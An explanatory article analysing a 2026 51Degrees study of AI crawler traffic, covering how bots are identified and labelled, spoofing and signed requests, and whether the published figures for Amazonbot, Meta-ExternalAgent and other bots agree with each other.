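# Amazon and Meta AI crawlers: the 2026 51Degrees study of website visits

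## What did the study find?

In the year to 29 May 2026, Amazon's web crawler made about 4.1% of all visits to the websites that the British data company 51Degrees monitors, and Meta's crawler made about 2.9%. Together, the two crawlers made 63% of the visits by the 72 AI-related bots that the company identified.

A bot is any program that visits websites automatically, and a crawler is a bot that goes from page to page copying what is there. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s because they can only list pages they have already copied. AI companies now run crawlers too. They train their models on enormous amounts of text and images, much of it from the open web, and the assistants built on those models look up pages to answer questions. Website owners pay for the servers that handle these visits, and many publishers object that AI companies take their work without asking.

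### What happens when a crawler visits a page

A crawler works through a list of web addresses. For each one, it sends the website's server a request for a single file, such as a page or an image on it. The server sends the file back, much as it would to a person's browser. The crawler stores the text and adds any newly linked addresses to its list.

No person views the page when a crawler copies it, and the site's owner may never know about it. Many common tools for counting visitors rely on a small script that runs in the visitor's browser, and a crawler that only copies the file never runs the script. Microsoft, which makes its own analytics tool, describes this activity as invisible to traditional tools. Detecting it requires looking at the requests as they reach the server.

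Each request normally includes a line of text, the user agent, in which the visiting program identifies itself. A browser's user agent usually contains the names of the browser and operating system. Amazon's crawler includes "Amazonbot" in its user agent, and Meta's includes "meta-externalagent". Site owners who find an unfamiliar name in their logs can look it up in a public list such as *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents* (Petrosyan, 2026), which pairs the names with the operators' official IP addresses.

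Most counts of AI bots begin with the user agent, which is weaker evidence than it looks because any program can send any user agent. A scraper can use the name of a famous crawler, which is known as spoofing, or it can send the same user agent as an ordinary copy of Chrome and pass for a person. 51Degrees warns in its technical documentation that a name in the user agent is only a claim. Signing each request with a cryptographic key that only the operator holds is a stronger method, but 51Degrees says only a handful of bots do this so far. Calvano (2025) points out in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that some bots deliberately try to hide what they are doing.

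Website owners rely on the same names when they try to turn crawlers away, usually through robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website. The owner names a crawler and lists which parts of the site it may read ("Allow") and which it may not ("Disallow"). The convention dates from 1994, and Calvano found the file on 94% of about 12.9 million sites. The file can't block crawlers, so each crawler's operator chooses whether to comply. The network company Cloudflare, in *Google's AI advantage*, calls robots.txt a way to express preferences, "not an enforcement mechanism".

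51Degrees counts sessions. A session is a group of requests that the counter treats as one visit, and press reports on the study use "session" and "visit" interchangeably. Loading a single web page can take dozens of requests, so the number of requests is a poor guide to the number of visits. If a person opens a news article and their browser loads forty files to display it, that is forty requests in one session. A crawler that copies 500 articles in one sweep might also count as one session, depending on how the counter groups requests.

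### Why AI companies send bots

AI companies can visit a web page for different reasons, and a site owner might welcome some visits but object to others. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, distinguishes between training crawlers, AI search crawlers and fetchers.

A training crawler collects pages in bulk, and its operator uses the text and images to train a model. An AI search crawler also visits many pages, but it builds an index, much like a search engine's, from which an AI assistant can find pages and cite them. This is usually better for the site owner, since a citation can bring a reader. A fetcher retrieves a page only when someone asks an assistant a question, to help with the answer, so its visits rise and fall with the number of people asking questions. The volume of a training crawler's visits depends instead on how much its operator decides to collect.

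AI agents are newer and the hardest to count. Known Agents, a firm that tracks bot traffic, uses the term for software that operates a web browser to carry out a task for a person, such as comparing prices or filling in a form, though some companies call all AI bots "agents". 51Degrees notes in its *bot detection* posts that such an agent may use a real copy of Chrome on a real laptop over a home connection, so nothing in the request is fake. A count that relies on bots identifying themselves will miss it.

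Large AI companies often run a separate bot for each purpose. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists three for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: GPTBot is the general AI crawler, OAI-SearchBot serves AI search, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages for the assistant. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, divides the same tasks among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. A publisher can therefore block GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot.

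These categories overlap in practice. Emmons, who leads a machine-learning team at Akamai, writes that AI search has always been tricky to define because its bots behave sometimes like crawlers and sometimes like fetchers. A single crawler may also serve several purposes, and outsiders have to rely on the operator's account of what happens to a page after the crawler copies it.

### The published figures

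51Degrees released its results on 3 September 2026. The advertising trade publication MediaPost covered them that day in *Chatbot Traffic Rises 60% YoY* (2026), as did Press Gazette, which covers the news business, in *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* (Brooker, 2026). The Media Leader followed four days later with *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026). According to these reports, the company analysed about three billion visits over twelve months. The table combines the shares that Benjamin and Brooker report with Brooker's counts for 29 May 2026.

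| Bot or company | Share of all sessions, year to 29 May 2026 | Sessions on 29 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 4.1% | 6.43 million |
| Meta-ExternalAgent (Meta) | 2.9% | 4.23 million |
| AhrefsBot (Ahrefs) | 2.3% | 2.17 million |
| BingBot (Microsoft) | 1.35% | 1.62 million |
| Anthropic | 0.19% | about 288,000 (ClaudeBot) |
| OpenAI | 0.09% | about 129,000 (OpenAI's search bot) |
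| Google Gemini | 0.0003% | – |

The top four bots made 85% of the sessions that 51Degrees attributed to its 72 AI-related bots. On 29 May, Amazonbot made about 22 visits for every one by Anthropic's ClaudeBot and about 50 for every one by OpenAI's search bot. ClaudeBot ranked seventh that day and OpenAI's search bot ninth; Brooker does not name the bots in fifth, sixth and eighth place. Amazon's lead over Anthropic and OpenAI is the finding most likely to surprise readers, since those companies make two of the best-known AI assistants and few people would think of Amazon first when they think of AI companies reading the web.

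The lower half of the table gives shares for whole companies, while the daily counts are for individual bots. It is not clear which of OpenAI's several bots the 0.09% includes. The daily counts are also hard to reconcile with a yearly total of three billion visits.

It is debatable whether AhrefsBot and BingBot belong on a list of AI bots. AhrefsBot gathers data for a marketing platform and a search engine called Yep, and BingBot builds the index for Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

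The 0.0003% in the last row, or three visits in a million, is far below Google's total share of visits. Google also collects material for its AI through its ordinary search crawler, as Benjamin explains. 51Degrees left that crawler out because nobody outside Google can tell which of its visits are for search and which are for AI.

How Amazon and Meta use the pages is less certain than the table might suggest. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* classifies both Amazonbot and Meta-ExternalAgent as bots that download content to train AI models. Other descriptions of Meta-ExternalAgent agree, though Cloudflare's 2025 article *From Googlebot to GPTBot* calls this use only "likely". The same article describes Amazonbot as gathering data for Amazon's search and AI applications, and MediaPost connects it with search results and with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Training is probably among Amazonbot's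 uses, but not all of that 4.1% necessarily went into training models.

The study's other main finding is that AI bots as a group accounted for 13% of sessions in May 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Press reports describe this as a rise of 62.5%, which is the relative increase in their share.

### Most AI bot visits, but not most visits

Amazon's and Meta's AI crawlers made 4.1% and 2.9% of visits to the monitored sites, or 7% together. The other 93% or so came from people, other AI bots, and bots unrelated to AI. Amazon and Meta made 63% of the visits by the 72 AI-related bots. Press Gazette's headline, "Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits", is therefore wrong, and overstates their share of all visits at least sevenfold. The text of Brooker's article describes the finding correctly.

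The other two headlines are also imprecise. MediaPost's uses "chatbot traffic", which readers could easily take to mean people who click through to a website from ChatGPT, but the study counted programs that collect pages. The Media Leader's headline refers to 13% of all web traffic, while 51Degrees' own product page for AI Identification specifies "website sessions (not total traffic)".

Brooker quotes Known Agents as finding that Amazonbot fetches far more pages per visit than a search crawler does. If that holds for the sites in the study, Amazonbot's share of requests and server load may well be larger than its 4.1% share of sessions. A count of sessions can't show whether it is.

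"All visits" is also limited to visits to sites that 51Degrees works with, in telecoms, advertising, media, retail, financial services and technology. The range of industries is broad, but the sites all belong to one company's clients and partners. A university library's site or a hobbyist's forum might get a very different mix of bots.

### Who 51Degrees is

James Rosewell founded 51Degrees in 2009 and still runs it. The Fonecast's *Making mobile websites work better* places the company in Berkshire, west of London, and describes its original business as helping websites recognise a visitor's device so that pages can suit the screen. This is called device detection, and it relies heavily on reading user agents. For example, 51Degrees (2023) announced a free tool that identifies a visitor's device from the user agent and related information. According to the timeline in its *Our vision*,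 the company added a product for telling humans from bots in 2025. Counting bots that give their names is therefore close to what it has done for years, and there is no obvious reason to doubt its competence.

51Degrees has a stake in the subject. The company sells data that identifies AI bots, and it announced the study's results along with a new product that helps publishers block such bots or charge them. The product maintains a list of AI bots and updates a site's robots.txt file to point them to the site's licensing terms. It also includes a contract written by Movement for an Open Web, a non-profit group that Rosewell co-founded and that campaigns against the way large technology companies use publishers' content. In comments to the press, Rosewell called AI bots "the most insidious" kind and spoke of "stolen content".

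51Degrees sells protection against AI bots, so it gains if their visits are numerous and growing. This does not show that its numbers are wrong, but the reported rise from 8% to 13% deserves more scrutiny than the ranking of companies. It is harder to see what 51Degrees would gain from putting Amazon at the top of the list rather than OpenAI.

The bigger difficulty is that 51Degrees itself has published little about the study. Its AI Identification page gives the 13% figure and the rise of "more than 60%" in a single sentence. Its blog index, *Blogs*, lists posts from late July to mid-November 2026, but none of them is a release of this study. The shares of the individual bots, the counts for 29 May and the 63% figure come only from the press reports.

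## How were AI bots identified and counted?

51Degrees counted a visit as an AI bot visit if the user agent contained the name of a bot that the company classes as AI-related. MediaPost reports that the figures include only bots that identify themselves. 51Degrees does not seem to have published a methods paper for the study, so the details here come from its general product documentation. The study probably used the crawler catalogue and labels described there, but it may have differed from the documented system in other ways.

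### From a visit to a label

The websites in the study belong to companies that work with 51Degrees. On these sites, 51Degrees' software reads each visitor's user agent and looks it up in a catalogue of known crawlers. According to 51Degrees' *Bots and security*, a data team monitors the web for new bots to add to the catalogue. If the software finds a match, it returns the crawler's name, what its operator uses the pages for, and whether any of those uses involves AI.

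The study's data on three billion visits most likely came from usage sharing, a feature that sends 51Degrees a copy of visitors' details, though none of the press reports mentions it. 51Degrees' *Usage sharing* (2022) explains that the feature is on by default. Customers who run the software on their own servers can switch it off, but cloud customers can't. Each record must include the user agent and the visitor's IP address, the number a server uses to address its reply.

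51Degrees set up usage sharing to learn about new phones and browsers. In its guide to the feature, the company describes large numbers of requests from one address as probable bot or test traffic, and less important to investigate. That priority makes sense for recognising new phones, but not for counting bots.

51Degrees uses CrawlerUsage values to label what an operator does with the pages. It took the AI-related values from Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets publishers state machine-readable terms of use, according to RSL Standard. It added values for other kinds of crawling. Staff assign each crawler one or more values, based on what its operator has published and on their own research.

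| CrawlerUsage value | What the operator uses the crawler for | AI use? |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Training or fine-tuning AI models | Yes |
| Index | Filling an AI system's internal index or retrieval database | Yes |
| Input | Supplying pages to an AI model for an answer or a search summary | Yes |
| Search | Building an ordinary search index and providing results | No |
| Discovery | Studying how easily people can find a site through search engines | No |
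| Analytics | Gathering data for marketing analytics | No |
| Preview | Creating previews of content | No |
| Feed | Aggregating news, information or data | No |
| Monitor | Checking that pages respond as expected | No |
| Archiving | Archiving data and websites | No |
| Security | Scanning sites for vulnerabilities | No |

A second property, IsArtificialIntelligence, is True if the crawler has at least one AI use and False if it has none. 51Degrees assumes that a crawler that doesn't read page content can't have an AI use. If the company can't work out what a crawler is for, the value is Unknown. Those crawlers were presumably left out of the AI total.

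The user agent of Meta's main AI crawler begins with "meta-externalagent/1.1", followed by a link to Meta's documentation. 51Degrees' *Meta's robots and crawlers* lists its values as Index and Train. Either value is enough to make IsArtificialIntelligence True, so every session under that name would count towards the AI total.

51Degrees labels each of Meta's other crawlers separately. Meta-WebIndexer, which builds the index for Meta AI's search results, has the values Index and Input. Meta-ExternalFetcher, which responds to users' requests, has Input, so both are also AI bots. FacebookExternalHit is not, because it only prepares the preview that appears when someone shares a link on one of Meta's apps. The 2.9% in MediaPost's report is for Meta-ExternalAgent alone, so Meta's AI bots together may have made somewhat more visits.

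The label applies to a crawler as a whole. If an operator used 95% of the pages its crawler collects for ordinary search and 5% for AI answers, all of that crawler's visits would still count as AI bot visits.

When the company introduced the property in 51Degrees' *AI Crawler Control* (2024), True meant only that a crawler gathered data for AI training. It now also covers AI indexes and AI answers. If the wider definition took effect during the study year, and 51Degrees labelled each visit by the definition then in use, part of the reported rise from 8% to 13% could come from the change in definition. Adding new bots to the catalogue could have a similar effect. Neither change would have contributed to the rise if the company applied one fixed set of labels to the whole period, but it is unclear from the press reports whether it did.

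### Why BingBot is in and Googlebot is out

AhrefsBot, which came third, is an odd member of the list. In 51Degrees' own categories, AhrefsBot's marketing work comes under Discovery and Analytics, and its work for the search engine Yep would come under Search. None of these is an AI use. Known Agents classifies AhrefsBot as a crawler for search engine optimisation, which means getting a site to rank higher in search results. Ahrefs may also use some of the pages for AI products, which would justify the AI label, but the press reports on the study don't give a reason for it.

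Counting BingBot as an AI bot is easier to defend. It is mainly a search crawler, but one AI use is enough under 51Degrees' rule. The marketing news site PPC Land explains that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, bases its answers on pages in Bing's index, a practice called grounding, which 51Degrees explicitly includes in its definition of Input. In *What is bingbot?*, Known Agents does not expect Microsoft to train models on what BingBot collects, but thinks blocking or allowing it could affect whether a site appears in AI chat and search.

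But much the same is true of Googlebot, Google's search crawler. Google acknowledges that it may use crawled data several times, and it offers site owners a separate robots.txt setting, Google-Extended, to control whether their pages help train future Gemini models. 51Degrees left Googlebot out because outsiders can't separate its search visits from its AI visits, but that reason applies equally to BingBot. On its product page, 51Degrees complains about crawlers that use a single request for both search results and AI overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with those results.

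It would be more consistent to include both search crawlers or neither. The top four bots made 85% of AI-related sessions, with Amazon and Meta making 63%. Removing the other two, AhrefsBot and BingBot, would raise Amazon and Meta's combined share to about 81%, but it would lower the overall level of AI bot traffic. AhrefsBot and BingBot made about 3.65% of all sessions over the year, so removing them might reduce the 13% reported for May 2026 to between 9% and 10%.

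51Degrees ranked Amazon first among the bots it chose to count, which did not include Googlebot. In Known Agents' measurements, Googlebot is almost four times as active as Amazonbot. If the ratio were similar on the sites in the study, Google would have ranked first.

### Visits that the count misses

The AI total does not include bots that pass themselves off as people, which 51Degrees told MediaPost it could not capture. The company sells a score that estimates how likely a visitor is to be human. A low score might suggest a bot, but it wouldn't show which company sent it or why.

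Some of these bots aren't trying to deceive anyone. The software developer Willison examined a request from ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser for its user. The request's user agent identified it as Chrome, but a separate line contained the address of ChatGPT's website. A system that checked only the user agent would have mistaken ChatGPT agent for a person.

This gap has probably been growing. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that newer AI systems increasingly use headless browsers, which are real browsers running without a visible window. The first AI assistants to read live web pages used purpose-built bots that identified themselves, such as ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot. If the shift to headless browsers continued into 2026, AI visits could have risen more steeply than 51Degrees reported.

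AI companies can also pay third parties to collect pages. Benjamin points out that these scrapers would appear in the study as other bots or as human traffic, so visits on Amazon's behalf could exceed 4.1%. But any of Amazon's competitors could be buying pages too, so a company with few visits under its own name might be getting more of its data from suppliers.

Some firms that crawl the web and sell the content to AI developers identify themselves, and Known Agents has a category for them. One of them, Parallel, runs a crawler called ShapBot, which makes about 6% of the visits Known Agents associates with AI training, slightly more than OpenAI's GPTBot. Site owners can't tell from ShapBot's name who will end up with their pages.

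### Fake bots and how to spot them

Spoofing inflates the counts, since a scraper that uses Amazonbot's name adds to Amazon's total. The usual check is the scraper's IP address. A false address is much harder to use than a false name, because the server would send the page to that address instead of to the scraper.

Amazon publishes the IP addresses that Amazonbot uses, and Google does the same for its common crawlers. A website can also look up the host names of Google's addresses, which follow a fixed pattern. If a visitor claims to be Amazonbot but its address isn't on Amazon's list, the site can treat it as a fake.

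Known Agents uses such checks to measure spoofing across more than 5,000 websites. It counts a page view as spoofed if the visitor claims to be a known bot but fails that bot's identity check. Fake Googlebot visits make up 0.4% of all page views, fake ChatGPT-User visits 0.2%, and fake Meta-ExternalAgent visits 0.1%. Amazonbot isn't among the fifteen most impersonated bots.

These numbers are less reassuring than they look because they are shares of all page views, including those by people. Meta-ExternalAgent makes about 2.1% of the bot traffic that Known Agents measures, and bots make about a third of page views, so the crawler accounts for roughly 0.7% of the total. If fake visits under Meta's name are 0.1% of all page views, about one in eight visits under that name would be fake, although the figures are so heavily rounded that the real proportion could be half as large or somewhat larger.

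Spoofing seems unlikely to explain Amazon's lead. If one in five Amazonbot visits in the study were fake, its share would drop from 4.1% to about 3.3%, still ahead of Meta and far ahead of OpenAI. Spoofing matters more for bots with small shares, which a single campaign could visibly change. Known Agents is currently tracking a campaign in which an attacker uses the names of AI bots while searching websites for passwords and configuration files left by AI coding tools. A count based on user agents would record those visits as AI crawling.

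It's not clear whether 51Degrees checked IP addresses in the study. Usage sharing would have given it the addresses it needed, but in 2022 it wrote that it used them only to check that incoming data was legitimate and representative, which is different from checking whether a particular visitor is really Amazonbot.

### Signed requests

A newer method, Web Bot Auth, identifies bots by cryptographic signatures instead of lists of addresses. The bot's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. The bot signs each request with the private key. The website it visits fetches the public key and checks the signature, which nobody could have produced without the private key. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, for instance, gives the location of the published keys for OpenAI's agent.

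The signature covers details of the request as well as the sender. In the example that Willison found, it covered the name of the website and the path of the page and expired after an hour, so someone who copied it couldn't use it to request a different page, or the same page the next day. An operator could instead share a secret password with each website, but Cloudflare considers that impractical because developers would have to maintain a separate one for each site.

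Signatures can have played little or no part in the study. Chokshi (2025), an executive at Akamai, called Web Bot Auth an emerging standard, and it was still unfinished when the study period ended in May 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on it (IETF, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is a June draft of the signing method. The agenda for a July meeting (IETF, 2026) gave equal time to that draft and to a proposal for authenticating bots anonymously. Because so few bots sign their requests yet, 51Degrees advises customers never to count a missing signature against a visitor.

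Even if every bot signed its requests, a signature would prove only who sent them, not what the operator later did with the pages.

### What 51Degrees has not disclosed

The press reports describe the kinds of sites in the study but give neither their number nor their names. A few very large sites could account for most of the three billion visits. If those sites were online shops, the ranking would mainly show which crawlers visit shops most. It's also unclear whether 51Degrees added up all the sessions or gave each site equal weight, as Known Agents does.

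The definition of a session is also missing, and it could affect the ranking of the bots. The study may have used records from usage sharing, which sends identical details only once within a set period to avoid repetition. 51Degrees says this period is 20 minutes at most by default. The limit works rather well for a person who reads several pages, since one visit produces about one record.

The number of records a crawler produces depends partly on how many IP addresses it uses, because the software compares addresses when it checks for repeat visits. A crawler that copied 500 pages of a site from one address within 20 minutes might produce just one record, but copying the same pages from 50 addresses would produce at least 50. A company could therefore rise in the ranking by using more addresses, without copying more pages. On very busy sites, the software may also run short of memory and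 discard its records of earlier visitors sooner, so it would count more repeat visits.

51Degrees' software can also track sessions by assigning a session number to requests that come from a script in the visitor's browser, according to the *SequenceElement Class Reference*. This is an unlikely basis for a study of crawlers, because many crawlers never run such scripts.

It is also unknown how sampling affected the figures. Customers with a lot of traffic can choose to share only a random percentage of their requests, although the Python version of the software shares all of them by default. A random sample wouldn't distort the mix of bots on any one site, but it would reduce that site's weight in the combined figures unless 51Degrees corrected for it, and the busiest sites have the most reason to sample.

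### Could commercial interest have affected the numbers?

51Degrees benefits commercially from a large and rising number of AI bot visits, and it could reach a high count without inventing visits, because it made several of the decisions about what to count as AI-related. Including AhrefsBot and BingBot raised the total, and any widening of the definition during the year would have raised it too. The customer base could also bias the count, since companies with a bot problem have more reason to buy bot detection.

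However, other decisions lowered the total. 51Degrees left out Googlebot and didn't add an estimate for bots disguised as people, though a company seeking the biggest possible number could have done both. Amazonbot and OpenAI's bots plainly belong on any list of AI bots, so the gap between them doesn't depend on whether the company counted borderline cases such as BingBot.

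## Do the published figures agree with one another?

The figures for 29 May 2026 agree almost exactly, but they are hard to reconcile with those for the whole year. Judging by that day's traffic, the study's total of three billion visits looks about sixteen times too small. There are innocent explanations, but the public reports don't show which is right.

### The counts for 29 May

The published session counts and percentages agree to within rounding. Amazonbot made 6.43 million sessions and Meta-ExternalAgent made 4.23 million, for a total of 10.66 million. Brooker says the two made 63% of the sessions by the 72 AI bots, which implies 10.66 ÷ 0.63 = 16.9 million sessions for all 72. Adding AhrefsBot and BingBot brings the sum to 14.45 million, or 85% of the sessions, which implies 14.45 ÷ 0.85 = 17.0 million.

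The rest of the ranking is also consistent with these figures. If the top four bots made 14.45 million of the 17 million sessions, the other 68 made about 2.55 million. ClaudeBot, in seventh place, and OpenAI's search bot, in ninth, account for 0.42 million of those, which leaves about 2.1 million for the 66 bots whose daily counts are not public. The bots in fifth and sixth place must each have made at least as many sessions as ClaudeBot's 288,000, or at least 576,000 together, which is well below 2.1 million.

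Brooker's wording doesn't make clear whether the 63% and the 85% describe the day or the year, but they almost certainly describe the day. Over the year, Amazon's and Meta's crawlers made 7.0% of all sessions. If that was 63% of AI bot sessions, AI bots made 7.0 ÷ 0.63 = 11.1% of all sessions. The top four made 10.65% of all sessions, and if that was 85% of AI bot sessions, AI bots made 10.65 ÷ 0.85 = 12.5%. The two results should match if both percentages describe the year, and the difference is too large to come from rounding.

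### One day against the year

AI bots made 13% of sessions in May 2026. If that share held on 29 May, when they made 17.0 million visits, the monitored sites had 17.0 ÷ 0.13 = 131 million sessions that day. At that rate, they would have nearly 48 billion a year. But three billion visits by people and bots over 365 days is only 8.2 million a day, about half the 29 May figure for AI bots alone.

The difference between the two sets of numbers more likely comes from how 51Degrees produced them than from an unusually busy day. Amazonbot's 4.1% of three billion visits works out at about 337,000 a day, so its count for 29 May was 19 times its daily average. The same calculation gives 18 times for ClaudeBot, 15 for BingBot and 11 for AhrefsBot. Crawlers run by unrelated companies are unlikely to all surge on the same Friday.

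The company may have analysed only some days of the year. At 131 million sessions a day, three billion sessions is about 23 days of traffic, close to the 24 days that a sample of two days a month would cover. This explanation needs the fewest assumptions, though no public account of the study mentions such a sample. 51Degrees' *Data Quality* charts crawler traffic for every week of the year, so the company collects data continuously and would have had to choose to use only part of it.

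Another possibility is that 51Degrees scaled up the daily counts to estimate the full traffic on its customers' sites. Customers send only a small sample of their traffic, and 51Degrees gives 10% as an example of what they might choose. If the average was about 6%, scaling up the counts for 29 May but not the yearly total would roughly explain the gap. Neither sampling alone nor the filter that 51Degrees uses to drop repeated records would explain it, because each would shrink both numbers equally.

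The two numbers might also be in different units. The *Data Quality* charts have "web sessions" in their titles, but the vertical axis reads "Requests (% of Total)". If the daily counts were requests and the three billion were sessions, an average Amazonbot session would contain 19 requests, which is believable. But BingBot's would contain 15, nearly as many, whereas Known Agents found that Amazonbot fetches far more pages per visit than a search crawler does. A simpler possibility is that the counts "on 29 May" are mislabelled and cover about two weeks ending on that date.

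This has little effect on the ranking, because multiplying every bot's count by the same number leaves the percentages unchanged, but it matters to anyone who wants to quote 6.43 million as the number of visits Amazonbot makes in a day.

### Different bots imply different totals

Dividing a bot's sessions on 29 May by its share of all sessions should give the same total for that day for every bot, but the results differ. The last column of the table shows what each bot's share on 29 May would be if the true total were 131 million.

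| Bot | Implied total for 29 May | Range allowed by rounding | Share over the year | Share on 29 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 157 million | 155–159 million | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 146 million | 143–149 million | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| AhrefsBot | 94 million | 92–97 million | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| BingBot | 120 million | 119–121 million | 1.35% | 1.2% |
| ClaudeBot | 152 million | 147–156 million | 0.19% | 0.22% |
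| OpenAI's search bot | 143 million | 135–152 million | 0.09% | 0.10% |

Rounding is too small to explain the spread. Brooker gives BingBot 1.3% instead of 1.35%, but using that figure would raise its implied total only to about 125 million. The most likely reason is that the shares are averages over twelve months, while the counts are for one day at the end. A crawler that became more active during the year would finish above its average. If that is the reason, Amazonbot was still gaining share in May 2026 and AhrefsBot was losing it, although a single day is weak evidence for a trend.

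The yearly shares of all the bots and companies named in the press, including the 0.04% that MediaPost reports for the AI search company Perplexity, add up to about 11.0%, so the average for all AI bots over the year must have been at least that high. If their share had climbed steadily from 8% to 13%, it would have averaged 10.5%. Rounding could account for most of the difference, but at least two unnamed bots were busier than ClaudeBot on 29 May, and including them would probably widen it. Either AI bots gained most of their share early in the study year, or the "yearly" shares describe a more recent period. 51Degrees could clear this up by publishing AI bots' share week by week, as it already does for crawlers in general.

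### What grew by 62.5%?

AI bots' share of sessions rose from 8% to 13%. That is an increase of five percentage points, or (13 − 8) ÷ 8 = 62.5% of the original share. The number of visits by AI bots would have grown by the same 62.5% only if the total number of sessions had stayed the same. In general:

growth in AI bot visits = 1.625 × (total sessions in May 2026 ÷ total sessions in May 2025) − 1

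If total traffic grew by 20%, AI bot visits grew by 95%. If total traffic fell by 10%, they grew by 46%.

The two growth rates would differ even if only AI bot traffic changed. Suppose a site had 10,000 sessions in May 2025, 800 of them by AI bots. If the other 9,200 stayed the same and AI bots made up 13% of all sessions a year later, they would account for about 1,375 sessions, 72% more than before.

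The press reports blur this distinction. Brooker and Benjamin both describe a 62.5% increase in bot traffic from AI companies. MediaPost correctly applies the figure to the percentage of sessions, but opens by reporting that visits rose by more than 60%. Press Gazette's subheading rounds 62.5% up to a "63% rise", which is easy to confuse with an unrelated figure, the 63% of AI bot sessions that Amazon's and Meta's crawlers made.

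The decimal place in 62.5% is also misleading, because the figure comes from dividing two rounded numbers. A share reported as 8% could be anything from 7.5% to 8.5%, and one reported as 13% anything from 12.5% to 13.5%, so the increase could be as low as 47% or as high as 80%. 51Degrees says "more than 60%" on its product page, which narrows the range if the company calculated it from unrounded figures.

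51Degrees has a good reason to report a share. Its customers come and go, and signing up a large website would increase the number of AI bot visits it records even if no crawler had changed its behaviour. A share is less sensitive to this, but if AI bots made up an unusually large part of the new site's visits, the combined share would still rise while every individual site's share stayed the same.

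DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, found that the volume of AI-related traffic rose 82.3% between July 2025 and June 2026 across more than 75,000 customer sites, according to *DataDome says bad bot traffic jumped 124%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). This would match the 62.5% growth in share on 51Degrees' sites if total traffic there had grown by about 12%, since 1.625 × 1.12 = 1.82. Growth of that size is plausible. DataDome also found that malicious bot traffic grew 124%, more than nine times faster than human traffic, so human traffic on its sites grew by less than 14%. Because the companies monitor different sites and may define AI traffic differently, the comparison shows only that their growth figures don't contradict each other.

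### How much depends on the definition of an AI bot?

Amazon's and Meta's 63% applies to one day. For the full year, dividing their 7.0% of sessions by AI bots' 13% share in May gives 54%. This is probably too low, because AI bots' average share over the year was presumably lower than in May, the final month. Dividing by 11.0%, the sum of the published shares, gives 64%, the highest possible figure. Either way, the two crawlers made more than half of the AI bot visits, if one accepts 51Degrees' list of AI bots.

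Removing any other bot from 51Degrees' list would strengthen the finding by raising Amazon and Meta's combined share of sessions, as long as both companies' crawlers stayed on the list. Without AhrefsBot, the two companies would have made 10.66 million of the 14.8 million sessions on 29 May, or 72%. Without BingBot as well, their share would have been 81%.

The finding is much more fragile if more crawlers are counted. 51Degrees left out Googlebot and has published no count for it. Amazon's and Meta's combined share would fall below half if the total exceeded 21.3 million sessions. Adding about 4.3 million Googlebot sessions, roughly as many as Meta's crawler made, would be enough.

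Googlebot probably made more than that. In Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, it accounted for 39% of all AI and search crawler traffic in July 2025. If Googlebot were added to the 51Degrees total and made up 39% of the new total, Amazon and Meta's combined share would drop from 63% to about 38%. If Googlebot were four times as active as Amazonbot, roughly the ratio Known Agents measured, the two companies' share would be about 25%. These are only illustrations, because both ratios come from other sets of websites. They also count every Googlebot visit as an AI visit, which overstates AI visits, but 51Degrees treats BingBot the same way.

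AI bots' share of all bot traffic is also less clear than the press reports suggest. Benjamin calls it relatively small and cites an estimate by the cloud company Fastly that bots make up 49% of web traffic. If the 13% and 49% figures held for the same sites, AI bots would account for 27% of bot traffic (13 ÷ 49).

### Does OpenAI's figure include all of its bots?

The study attributes 0.09% of sessions to OpenAI, but this figure probably covers only the company's search bot. Dividing the search bot's count in the table above by 0.09% gives a total of 143 million sessions, close to the totals for Amazonbot, Meta-ExternalAgent and ClaudeBot. If the 0.09% also covered OpenAI's other bots, the search bot's share would be smaller and the implied total larger. For example, if the search bot made a third of OpenAI's visits, its share would be 0.03% and the implied total 430 million, far from the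 total for any other bot. The 0.09% could still cover all of OpenAI's bots if the search bot became much busier just before 29 May, but the simpler explanation is that it covers the search bot alone.

In a blog post from November 2026, 51Degrees itself lists four OpenAI bots: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT-User and OAI-AdsBot. Omitting OAI-AdsBot is probably minor, since OpenAI says it visits only pages that advertisers submit for ads on ChatGPT. The omission of the training crawler GPTBot and the fetcher ChatGPT-User is more significant, because Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* (2025) lists both among the six largest AI bots by volume, along with OAI-SearchBot.

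The daily counts limit how much could be missing. The 66 bots without published counts made about 2.1 million sessions on 29 May. If OpenAI had run all of them, its total would have been about 2.3 million, or 1.7% of all sessions. That is about a third of Amazonbot's count and just over half of Meta-ExternalAgent's. So OpenAI ranks behind Amazon and Meta, at least among bots that identify themselves and are on 51Degrees' list, but its true share could be many times the published 0.09%.

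The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is less reliable. Anthropic's 0.19% matches the count for ClaudeBot, which collects training data, so the comparison seems to be between Anthropic's training crawler and OpenAI's search bot. Benjamin suggests that OpenAI's share may be so low because it had already scraped most of the open web by May 2025. But if OpenAI's 0.09% excludes GPTBot, it doesn't support that explanation.

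## Do other measurements also put Amazon and Meta first?

Other measurements support Meta's high rank but not Amazon's, and none of the main ones puts Amazonbot first. In 2026, Meta's crawlers were the busiest AI bots on security company DataDome's network and among the three busiest crawlers on Cloudflare's. Amazonbot came eighth on Cloudflare's network in the spring and fifth among the AI bots that Known Agents tracked in November.

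### Where Meta and Amazon rank

DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) covers April to June 2026, which overlaps with the end of the 51Degrees study. It counts requests by AI bots to the sites of more than 400 enterprises. Meta-ExternalAgent made 5.3 billion of the 17.7 billion requests, or 30%, which is close to the crawler's 25% share of AI bot sessions in the 51Degrees count for 29 May. Meta-WebIndexer, Meta's AI search crawler, made another 3.75 billion requests.

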